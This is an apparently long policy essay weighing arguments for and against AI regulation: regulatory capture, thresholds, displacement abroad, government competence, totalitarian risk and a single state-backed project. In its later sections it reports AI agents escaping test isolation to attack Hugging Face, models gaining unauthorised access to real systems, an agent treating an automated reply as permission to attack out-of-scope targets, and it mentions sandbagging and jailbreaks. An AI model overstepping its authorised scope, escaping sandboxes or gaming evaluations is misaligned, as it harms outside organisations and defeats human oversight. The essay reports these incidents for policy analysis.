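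Gundlach and colleagues argue that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones, because each increase in computing power improves a model by less than the last. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts with the same budget and increases it about 3.6-fold every year. With their main figures, the richer developer's advantage, measured by average error in predicting text, grows for a little over three years and then shrinks. With an older estimate of how computing power affects that error, the advantage starts to shrink after about ten years.

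The evidence for this convergence is mixed. On a test of knowledge and reasoning called MMLU-Pro, the gap between the best commercial models and those costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) shrank a great deal. But no model can score more than 100 percent, so scores on any test will converge once the leaders approach the top. When the researchers compared models by size instead of price, the results were inconclusive. They are also unsure whether their argument applies to models that learn from trial and error or from AI-generated data, as many leading models now do. The 2.8-fold rate describes past improvement in predicting text and may not hold for dangerous skills.

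A company can also design its products to stay just below a threshold. When the United States banned exports of its most powerful AI chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones to sell there. Regulators could set thresholds by test scores instead of computing power, but a developer might train a model to do badly on the official test. The number of users is probably a worse measure. A bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have required licences only from platforms with many users and high sales. Such a rule could miss a developer like OpenAI, which was fairly obscure until it released ChatGPT.

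### Ethics boards, environmental review and nuclear power

People on both sides of the debate compare AI regulation with older systems that require officials or committees to approve work in advance. These comparisons are more useful if we ask what burdens each system imposed, whether it made people safer and how hard it was to change.

The 2023 post cites institutional review boards, the US ethics committees that approve research on people, as a reason to expect misdirected effort. It gives no details, but some cases support it. In the 2000s, intensive care units in Michigan introduced a simple checklist for inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds. In 2007 a federal office decided that the project had broken the rules on ethical review and consent, and the researchers stopped collecting data. The office let the work continue a few months later, after public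 criticism.

The number of people the boards protect is much harder to estimate. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, covered 43 studies and found that boards varied in how they applied the same regulations and how long they took. They concluded that researchers still needed to find out how well the boards protected participants, so the benefits could still be large. Congress created the modern system after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with untreated syphilis for decades. The government proposed a major reform of the system in 2011, but the new rules, which ended yearly reviews for many low-risk studies, did not take general effect until 2019.

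Environmental review is the post's example of officials favouring familiar applicants. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, US agencies must study a project's effects on the environment before approving it. The White House office that oversees these reviews found that full impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. But only a small minority of projects need one, and most qualify for an exemption.

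According to the post, these exemptions speed up oil and gas projects but not many similar renewable ones. This is partly true. In 2005 Congress created exemptions for certain oil and gas wells on federal land, while geothermal exploration companies, which drill in much the same way, had to wait until 2024 for comparable help from the agency that manages most of that land. But because Congress created the oil and gas exemptions, they are poor evidence of how officials tend to behave. The oil industry's political influence could explain them just as well, which would make this a possible case of regulatory capture.

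The National Environmental Policy Act shows that a regulatory procedure can be slow without preventing harm. It requires federal agencies to study environmental harm but not to prevent it, so an agency can approve a damaging project once it has completed the review. Congress did not set general deadlines for these reviews until 2023, 53 years after the Act took effect. An AI law that required a risk assessment but set no limit on risk would likewise let developers release a dangerous system once they had assessed it.

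Nuclear power is the most useful of the three examples, because both sides can cite it. In the United States, nobody may build or run a commercial reactor without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. People who want strict licensing for AI can point to American nuclear plants' excellent safety record. Even the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 had no detectable effect on public health.

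Critics can point to the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which started operating in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost around $35 billion instead of the $14 billion their owners had expected. Regulation accounts for only part of such overruns. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that low productivity on construction sites was another important cause.

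The greater harm may have come from what people used instead. Coal kills far more people than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, mainly through air pollution. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that closing reactors in Germany led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because power plants burned more coal and other fossil fuels. The study measured the effects of a decision to close reactors, not of licensing, but a licensing system that makes reactors too expensive to build would do harm in the same way. A regulator can make every reactor safer and still leave the public worse off if its legal duties cover reactors but not the coal plants that replace them.

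Whether AI licensing would have this effect depends on what people would use instead of the models it blocks. If they switched to equally powerful models from less careful developers, licensing could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. If they used older models or none, they would mainly lose the benefits of the new ones.

### Moving development abroad

The 2023 post describes a global version of that second outcome. A hit film in which an AI kills everyone on Earth frightens Americans, and the United States shuts down its AI companies and bans connecting more than a handful of advanced chips. Some researchers move to India and Australia, which the government cannot pressure because it needs them as allies against China. New technology makes China, India and other countries more powerful, and the United States loses influence over them. Within one to four years, AI is as capable as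 it would have been without the ban, but the work happens in the countries that care least about safety. The safety research that Americans did on weak systems in the meantime is nearly useless. The writer does not think this exact outcome is particularly likely.

The weakest part of this argument is how quickly other developers would catch up. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. If those gaps still hold and other developers keep up their pace, they would need less than a year to reach the point at which the Americans stopped. But they might slow down once the leaders stopped, because developers who are behind can copy methods that have already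 worked and train their models on the leaders' output.

The lag also gives a rough idea of how much a country can regulate and still keep its lead. Suppose the lead is seven months and foreign developers carry on as before. A safety test that delays every American model by two months reduces the lead to five months, where it stays. A rule that slows American progress by a fifth shortens the lead by 2.4 months a year and eliminates it in just under three years. A complete ban eliminates it in seven months. Displacement is therefore a much stronger objection to a long ban by one country than to a short test before release. A disclosure rule delays nothing, so it gives companies little reason to leave.

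Evidence from other industries suggests that few companies move to escape regulation. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, a review of research on pollution rules, Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017) found that strict rules affected trade and where companies built plants, but much less than other factors did. AI researchers can move more easily than a steelworks can, though their data centres can't. Most of the rules studied raised costs only moderately, so the findings are weak evidence of how companies would respond to a ban that closed an entire industry.

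The scene also assumes that the countries taking over would be less careful. China has had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, which shows that its government is willing to restrict its own AI companies. Those rules deal largely with political content, though, so they don't show that China would control catastrophic risks.

Supporters of strict rules have three main replies to the objection that development would move elsewhere. One is that AI companies everywhere depend on a few chip suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips for AI, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. If the United States banned frontier training at home and worked with Taiwan and the Netherlands to limit exports, developers in India or China would struggle to replace what American companies had been doing. Guha and colleagues note that governments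 turned to hardware controls because software is hard to stop at a border.

Companies can also work around hardware controls, as Nvidia did by designing slower chips for China, and governments don't always maintain the controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Limits on chips also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.8 each year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can match their current models in a little over two years.

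Another reply is that a country can regulate what foreign companies sell there. The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, so an American developer can't avoid the Act by moving to Singapore if it still wants European customers. This gives large markets considerable power over commercial products. It doesn't help against a developer that stays out of the market, or against a model that causes harm before anyone sells it. Guha and colleagues expect that unlicensed development abroad would be difficult to stop even if America's allies adopted similar licences.

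Finally, governments can agree on shared limits, which would remove the advantage of moving. Arms control history suggests that such agreements depend heavily on inspection. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. An AI agreement could rely on inspecting large data centres, which use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

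## Whether governments would handle advanced AI worse than companies do

Even a rule that targets the right danger and covers every developer gives officials power they may use badly. In his 2024 exchange with supporters of regulation, Richard Ngo feared that governments would be worse at alignment than companies. People often conflate that fear with others. They may mean that regulators would make developers use poor alignment methods, that governments would take over AI development and do it badly, or that a state that controlled advanced AI would use it to repress people.

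### Which rules could cause each failure

Regulators can impose a poor alignment method only if a rule specifies which method developers must use. Suppose a law required developers to train their models on human ratings of the models' answers, which is a common technique. If researchers later found that this taught models to seem well behaved when they weren't, companies would have to keep using it until the legislature changed the law.

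A government can develop AI badly only if it owns or directs a development project, but it can use AI for repression by buying a capable system from a company. A government that handles AI competently can still use it this way. Progress in alignment would even make AI more useful for repression, because a dictator can't rely on a system that ignores orders. Evidence that officials are good at alignment should therefore reassure people who fear an accident, but not people who fear a police state.

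| Kind of rule | Poor methods imposed on developers | State does the development | State gains control over powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | no | no | no |
| Audit | only if the law dictates what auditors must demand | no | no |
| Licensing | yes, through the conditions for approval | no | partly, because officials can threaten to refuse |
| Pause | no, though it may stop useful research | only if state projects are exempt | depends on exemptions and on how officials monitor it |
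| State-run project | yes | yes | yes |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI partly because he expected companies to capture the likely rules, made proposals at both ends of this table in the same discussion. At a minimum, he wanted developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do and to publish a document explaining what goals and constraints their models are supposed to have, and why anyone should believe the models have them. Such a rule would let developers choose their own methods while allowing outsiders to judge their reasons. At the other extreme, he suggested that all research on artificial general intelligence take place in one United Nations project, with member countries voting on each major training run. Officials would then have sole responsibility for the quality of alignment work and sole control of the result.

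Disclosure could still lead to a government takeover if the reports alarmed politicians enough. But politicians hear frightening news about AI even without a disclosure law.

### Expertise and pay

Ngo was commenting on *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024), which set out much of the case against government competence. The essay argued that governments have poor incentives to reduce long-term dangers and strong incentives to develop AI for their own purposes, and that they may be less interested or skilled in safety techniques.

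His evidence about skill came from legislators. At a 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence threatened humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of the effect on jobs. This is fair evidence that senators should not write alignment methods into law, but poor evidence about the skill of the specialists a government can hire.

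The best-known of those specialists work at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It has more than 100 technical staff, and its research leaders have run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In one case they broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice.

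However, finding a gap in a model's safeguards is easier than closing one, because an attacker needs only one way through and the developer has to block them all. AISI also receives no information about how the leading models are trained. Its record shows that a government can employ people who test models very well, but not that they could build a safer model.

Pay is an obstacle to governments recruiting AI experts. Apart from senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down offers worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it looked likely to reach $900 billion. AISI can evidently recruit people who care more about the work than the money, but a government can't count on finding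 thousands of them. A state-run project could avoid civil service pay limits by using contractors, as the United States does at its nuclear weapons laboratories.

Britain has also spent far more than the United States. Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised it another £120 million in October 2026. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gets $10 million a year. Anthropic plans to spend about 20 times that on embedded evaluation alone.

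Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) struggles to attract testers who could easily earn more in industry. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would provide the centre with $20 million, though he says it needs closer to $100 million a year.

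Even so, CAISI has done useful work. It said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. In 2025 its staff found two new security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer. They first thought an attacker could not use the flaws, but when they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, the full attack succeeded about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Although OpenAI had good reason to flatter a government partner, it had no obvious reason to invent flaws in its own product.

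### Speed

Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told The New York Times that she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with governments. Her institute's own estimates support that concern. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, and two models then "substantially exceeded" even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

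AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The result has limits, many of which AISI pointed out itself. The network had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections. Its staff had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the computers outside them, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains.

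The episode is still stronger evidence against AISI's forecasting than against its testing. AISI built a test hard enough to separate the new models from GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, and it told the public what the new models could do. AISI can also work quickly. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reported significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, came out six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026.

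Companies also misjudge the pace of AI development. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, recalled that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him in 2023 that the speed had surprised even them. Government slowness is a much stronger argument against fixing technical methods in law, since a legislature can't revise them every few months, than against giving a technical agency access to new models.

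### Secrecy and political control

An alignment mistake is easier to catch if many people can look for it. But a government may hide its work for a good reason, such as keeping weapons instructions from terrorists, or a bad one, such as avoiding embarrassment, and outsiders often can't tell which.

American policy became more secretive in 2026. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it still had not released the text in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. AISI publishes more but also withholds a lot.

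The larger problem in Washington was that competent staff had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in the capital, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to Anthropic. The administration later imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, then reversed the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the models only days before they went offline, and its results apparently had little effect. The outcome depended on a struggle among cabinet members, White House aides and business leaders.

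The director's replacement resigned after a few months. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI and still had no permanent head. Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), citing two unnamed former officials. Critics feared the White House might soften findings to please the industry. Others thought being close to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

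Oliver Sourbut, who worked at the British institute, replied to Tabarrok in 2024 that smart people there took misuse and misalignment seriously. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also said the situation felt "contingent and precious". The American experience since then suggests he was right to worry. An agency can recruit good people in a year or two and then lose its influence in a week, so a state-run project that starts well may not stay that way.

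### Military rivalry

Tabarrok's main historical example is nuclear technology. Governments strictly controlled it and held back civilian nuclear power while racing one another to build the most dangerous weapons in history. He expects governments to treat AI the same way, restricting private developers while continuing to build military systems, and thinks they might take risks with those systems to stay ahead.

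American officials now give him plenty of support. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) reports that President Trump considers outpacing China a higher priority than answering public concerns about AI. In October 2026 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose other leaders include the Pentagon's technology chief. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high," as quoted in STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

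Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of removing safeguards to avoid falling behind a rival country. He thinks this policy makes countries less secure and that real security threats call for stronger rules. If he is right about how governments behave, rivalry makes them worse developers of AI and also makes them likely to regulate private developers too little.

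Tabarrok admits that competition may push private AI development too fast as well. But a government can restrain companies that race each other, while no higher authority can restrain governments. Rivalry between governments is therefore one of the better reasons to oppose a national AI project, but a weak reason to oppose an audit law, which doesn't give the army any AI to compete with.

### Short terms of office and share prices

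Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country, and often after its current leaders had left office. Tabarrok therefore expects politicians to ignore the risk, and cites public debt and climate change as examples. The commenter cousin_it found it odd to conclude that companies should handle the danger instead, since they care about next quarter's profits.

Tabarrok replied that companies take better account of the future than governments do, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. Even a farmer about to retire has a reason to look after the soil, since exhausted soil would lower the price of the farm. A politician close to a term limit has no comparable asset to sell and so lacks this incentive.

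Share prices give AI companies a reason to look beyond the next quarter. Investors have valued these companies at hundreds of billions of dollars because of profits they expect years from now, and a disaster that destroyed those profits would cost shareholders a lot of money. But a company's share price leaves out most of the harm it does to other people, just as the price of a farm leaves out the fish that its fertiliser kills downstream.

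Suppose, with invented figures, that a company is worth $1 trillion and can earn an extra $15 billion by skipping some safety tests. Skipping them creates a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would make the company worthless and do $20 trillion of harm to everyone else. In billions of dollars, the expected effects are

for shareholders: 15 − 0.01 × 1,000 = +5

for everyone, shareholders included: 15 − 0.01 × (1,000 + 20,000) = −195

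The share price should rise if the company skips the tests, even though investors have correctly accounted for the risk to their own money. Letting victims sue would not change this much, because a disaster would already wipe out the company, and shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Shareholders may fear for their own lives, but a share price doesn't measure that.

Tabarrok accepts that private AI development has "large externalities", or harms to outsiders, but objects that nobody has shown governments can reliably improve matters. A commenter writing as tlevin answered that Tabarrok had shown only what governments do by default, and listed rules that worked, including bans on leaded petrol and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The CFC ban is especially relevant because governments agreed to stop damage that was global and would have lasted for decades. It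 helped that substitutes existed and that few companies made the chemicals. Climate policy supports Tabarrok's objection, but fossil fuels are harder to replace than CFCs and have more producers. Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but no obvious substitute.

cousin_it also thought that Tabarrok's argument proved too much. If politicians followed only their own interests until the end of their terms, they would sell every decision to the highest bidder, and democracy would be pointless. Voters do sometimes elect people who care about what happens later. That doesn't make politicians farsighted, but it means that term limits alone can't settle the question.

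### How well companies have controlled their own models

The competence argument compares governments with companies, so it also needs evidence that companies do the job well. Events in 2026 damaged that case.

In July OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on AI agents inside a system meant to isolate them. The agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR, which later investigated, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been mostly an attempt to find out how the test would score them. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI says it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

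The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own tests. A misconfiguration had left a third-party testing environment connected to the open internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and the Anadolu news agency reported that the tests went back to April. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

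Some of these failures had simple causes, such as misconfiguration. The misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests exposed real organisations, while the one in AISI's Zero Energy test had consequences only inside a simulation.

In a simulation AISI ran in September, GPT-6 Astra carried out complete attacks on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. After AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out anything beyond the listed local systems, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

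AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. A more capable model finishes more of the attacks it starts, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to attack. Even so, a leading company had built a model that went beyond its instructions more often than its predecessors, and a government body measured this before the public release.

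These incidents show that companies don't have alignment under control and that officials could do more than get in the way, but they don't prove that governments would have done better. Companies train almost all the leading models, so governments have no comparable record of running such systems. A military laboratory that lost control of 700 agents might also have classified the incident.

### Regulated and unregulated companies

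Under most proposed laws, the companies' engineers would still train and align the models, with some outside checks and extra paperwork. The relevant comparison is therefore between the same companies with and without the rules. An official doesn't have to be a better engineer than the people at OpenAI to check their work, just as a fire inspector doesn't have to know how to design a building to notice a blocked exit.

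A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much even a weak inspector can add. Suppose a company finds 90 percent of the serious faults in its models, and official testers find only 30 percent of whatever the company missed. The share of faults that nobody finds is then

0.10 × 0.70 = 7%

Without the officials it would be 10 percent, so poor testers have removed nearly a third of the remaining danger. The calculation changes if compliance work distracts the company's own safety staff, as in the story of Alice. If they now find only 85 percent of faults, the share that nobody finds is

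0.15 × 0.70 = 10.5%

and the rule has made the models slightly less safe. With these figures, the rule helps as long as the company's own rate stays above about 86 percent. Whether a rule is worth having depends on how much the officials find that the company missed and how much of its attention they take up. Neither quantity depends on who is better at alignment overall.

Some evidence suggests that AISI finds things companies miss. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documents about GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's about Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI discovered, but none from CAISI. Companies then try to fix what the testers find. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round a model's safety rules in general, rose from minutes to several hours over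 several generations of models.

Companies might have made much of that progress without AISI. They also cooperate voluntarily, so this is evidence that official testing can be useful, but not evidence of what a binding law would do. A law could make officials' access more secure, but it could also make companies more defensive and take up their safety teams' time with paperwork. Officials who depend on outside auditors would add less than officials who can test models themselves.

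Giving officials a veto makes their mistakes more serious, because a wrong decision can then block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. The Mythos and Fable affair shows how badly informed such decisions can be. But the administration made those decisions using powers it already had, without a comprehensive AI law. Because no law required politicians to listen to CAISI, they were free to decide without consulting the government's own experts.

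### Repression

Ngo also feared that regulation would cause a catastrophe through totalitarianism. He was thinking of rules that would satisfy people who put P(doom), the probability that advanced AI leads to existential catastrophe, above 80 percent. He suggested that someone who put it at 10 percent might no longer be their natural ally. Kokotajlo asked which seriously proposed rules had a significant chance of causing such an outcome, and Ngo named none in the exchange.

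A long worldwide pause on training advanced AI is the regulation most likely to do more harm than good, because the powers needed to enforce it would cause harm even if nobody intended it. Inspectors would have to check that no one was secretly training a forbidden model. As training became more efficient, they would have to extend their searches from a few huge data centres to smaller and perhaps private computers, and their agency might become hard to remove.

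An inspection scheme can limit how much inspectors see. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. This would work well in large data centres, but it would give people little reassurance about their privacy once officials wanted to check everybody's laptop.

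One commenter said that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that he arguably had, and his parents definitely had. He thought advanced AI itself made totalitarianism more likely, and he supported a pause partly to gain time to deal with that danger.

Dictators have traditionally needed many soldiers, police officers, clerks and informers to repress people, and regimes have fallen when enough of them refused to obey. AI that could watch everyone and do those jobs would remove that check. This could happen even without regulation, since a government could buy the technology from a lightly regulated company, or the company's leaders could use it to seize power themselves.

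Kokotajlo agreed, and said he supported some kinds of AI regulation partly because they would reduce the risk. His disclosure rule is meant to prevent secret projects to build general AI. If the public, rival companies and legislators all know what the most powerful systems can do, a small group will find it harder to gain a decisive advantage unnoticed. The rule would have to cover government projects too, but governments are likely to exempt their own.

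One participant in the discussion repeated an argument that the Soviet Union would have survived with the computers of 2020. Wei Dai called this pure speculation, because even China still relies on markets and nobody seemed to be trying to plan a whole economy by computer. That is a reasonable doubt about central planning, but it is less reassuring about surveillance, which doesn't require planning an economy.

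The risk of totalitarianism is a reason to oppose particular government powers, such as unlimited inspection or exclusive control of the best models, and to support rules that expose powerful projects to public view.

### A single state-backed project

Some researchers want governments to go further and build frontier AI themselves. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot project, grow with experience, absorb the remaining frontier projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. He believes such a project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful, and less prone to misuse, than one run by a technology company or a single nation.

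Part of his case is the cost of training frontier models. GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and he thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. That would require a data centre with tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, which he estimated is as much as a city of a million people uses. Building up to that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If only a few giants can afford to train frontier models, the public can't rely on market competition to restrain them and has to choose which giant to trust.

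The other part of the argument is about security. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five levels on a security scale from the research organisation RAND, so none could be confident of stopping organised cybercriminals or its own disloyal employees, let alone a foreign intelligence service. Governments have long experience of guarding secrets from spies, and a joint project could concentrate training in a few protected sites. It would also end the race among its members, who could then delay a training run for safety reasons without falling behind each other.

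Belfield says his scenarios would be much less motivating if computing power stopped being the main source of progress. If equally capable models keep getting cheaper to train, other developers would soon catch up with a single project unless the state forbade it. Enforcing that ban would require much more policing than building the project would.

The main argument against centralisation is that it would make a dangerous concentration of power more likely. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued this in *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), and thought a single project's effects on racing and security were unclear. When several companies have similar models, none can easily dominate the others, and a government that misuses one company's model faces rivals with comparable tools. A single project removes those rivals. It might also provoke China to start its own project, which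 would replace a race between companies with a race between armed states. Although one site is easier to guard than five, it is also a much more valuable target.

Bringing in allies would help guard against Washington misusing the technology, because other governments could object. How much it would help depends on who controls the chips, the data centres and the trained model. The United States would probably control them in a project it led, and in 2026 its president's staff overrode or ignored their own technical experts. Kokotajlo's United Nations version, in which countries vote on training runs after hearing their own experts, would spread control more widely, but it would be much harder to agree on, and rival governments might paralyse it.

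A state-backed project therefore needs far more trust than any other proposal. Its designers must assume that the government will stay competent and restrained for decades, including under leaders they would not have chosen. AISI's record supports the view that a government can be competent at testing for a few years, but it is far from enough to support that larger assumption.

### Governments that build AI anyway

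These objections to government AI are weaker as arguments against regulation if governments would build AI anyway. quetzal_rainbow, the commenter who raised this with Ngo, suggested that anyone who wanted to stop bad government work on alignment should prohibit it by law. David Mathers made a similar point to Tabarrok. He argued that a state doesn't choose a single "amount of government", since it can leave OpenAI alone and spend lavishly on military AI, or regulate OpenAI strictly and spend nothing on military AI.

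The United States has come close to combining self-regulation for companies with secretive military AI. Its president relies on companies to police themselves, while the Pentagon has its own organisation for frontier AI. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts urged the Pentagon to tell the public more about it. People who fear secretive military AI already have reason to worry, and defeating a disclosure bill for private companies would not make the Pentagon more open.

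Tabarrok's answer is that strict rules for companies would slow civilian AI while military and police uses continued, so the most dystopian uses would gain ground relative to the rest. Mathers replied that the military depends on basic science that companies do for commercial reasons, so anything that slows the companies slows the military too. Mathers is probably right about the present, when governments mostly buy or adapt commercial models. Tabarrok's concern would become more serious if governments started training frontier models themselves, or if a pause exempted national security and so left AI development to the people whose incentives he criticises most.

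## The 2025–2026 dispute over whether AI companies seek capture

Since 2025 much of the argument about capture has centred on Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, keeps asking governments to regulate his industry. Some critics say he wants strict rules that would hold back competitors, while others say he wants weak rules that would keep stricter ones from passing.

### Accusations from both sides

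In June 2025, when Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* and called for a federal transparency standard. Three researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, replied in Tech Policy Press that such a standard could be as harmful as no regulation. They feared that Congress would require a few disclosures and stop the states from requiring anything more. They cited facial recognition as a precedent. As demands for bans grew in 2019, several technology companies switched from resisting regulation to saying they supported it. Washington State later passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that relied on optional audits, although many campaigners had wanted to ban police use of the technology entirely.

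In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made nearly the opposite accusation, writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported was aimed at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

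If Sacks is right, Anthropic would push for strict rules that apply to its smaller rivals, whereas the AI Now researchers' accusation implies that it would push for a mild federal law that overrides stricter state ones.

### From disclosure to the power to block models

In June 2026 Amodei asked for more than transparency, and his *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why he had not done so earlier. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so he thought a detailed law would probably create pointless work and miss the worst risks. He said Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. He wrote that a company given a rigid list of requirements could easily spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that turned out to matter very little. He therefore supported disclosure laws first, and says Anthropic helped pass the ones in California,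 New York and Illinois.

By June he thought some dangers were clear enough to test for, and he wanted the government to regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. The testers could be officials or government-licensed private bodies, as in the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed.

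OpenAI published its own governance framework the same month. It called for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI presented these as a list of obligations, even though some can't work until the government has taken other steps.

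### Sacks's reply: slow down without permission

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Three days later Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

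His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Sacks answered the next day, in the post that Townhall reprinted. He told Amodei and Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, because their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He said they already had commercial reasons to do so, since a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer predictable products. If they demanded a regulatory framework first, he would take it as another attempt at capture.

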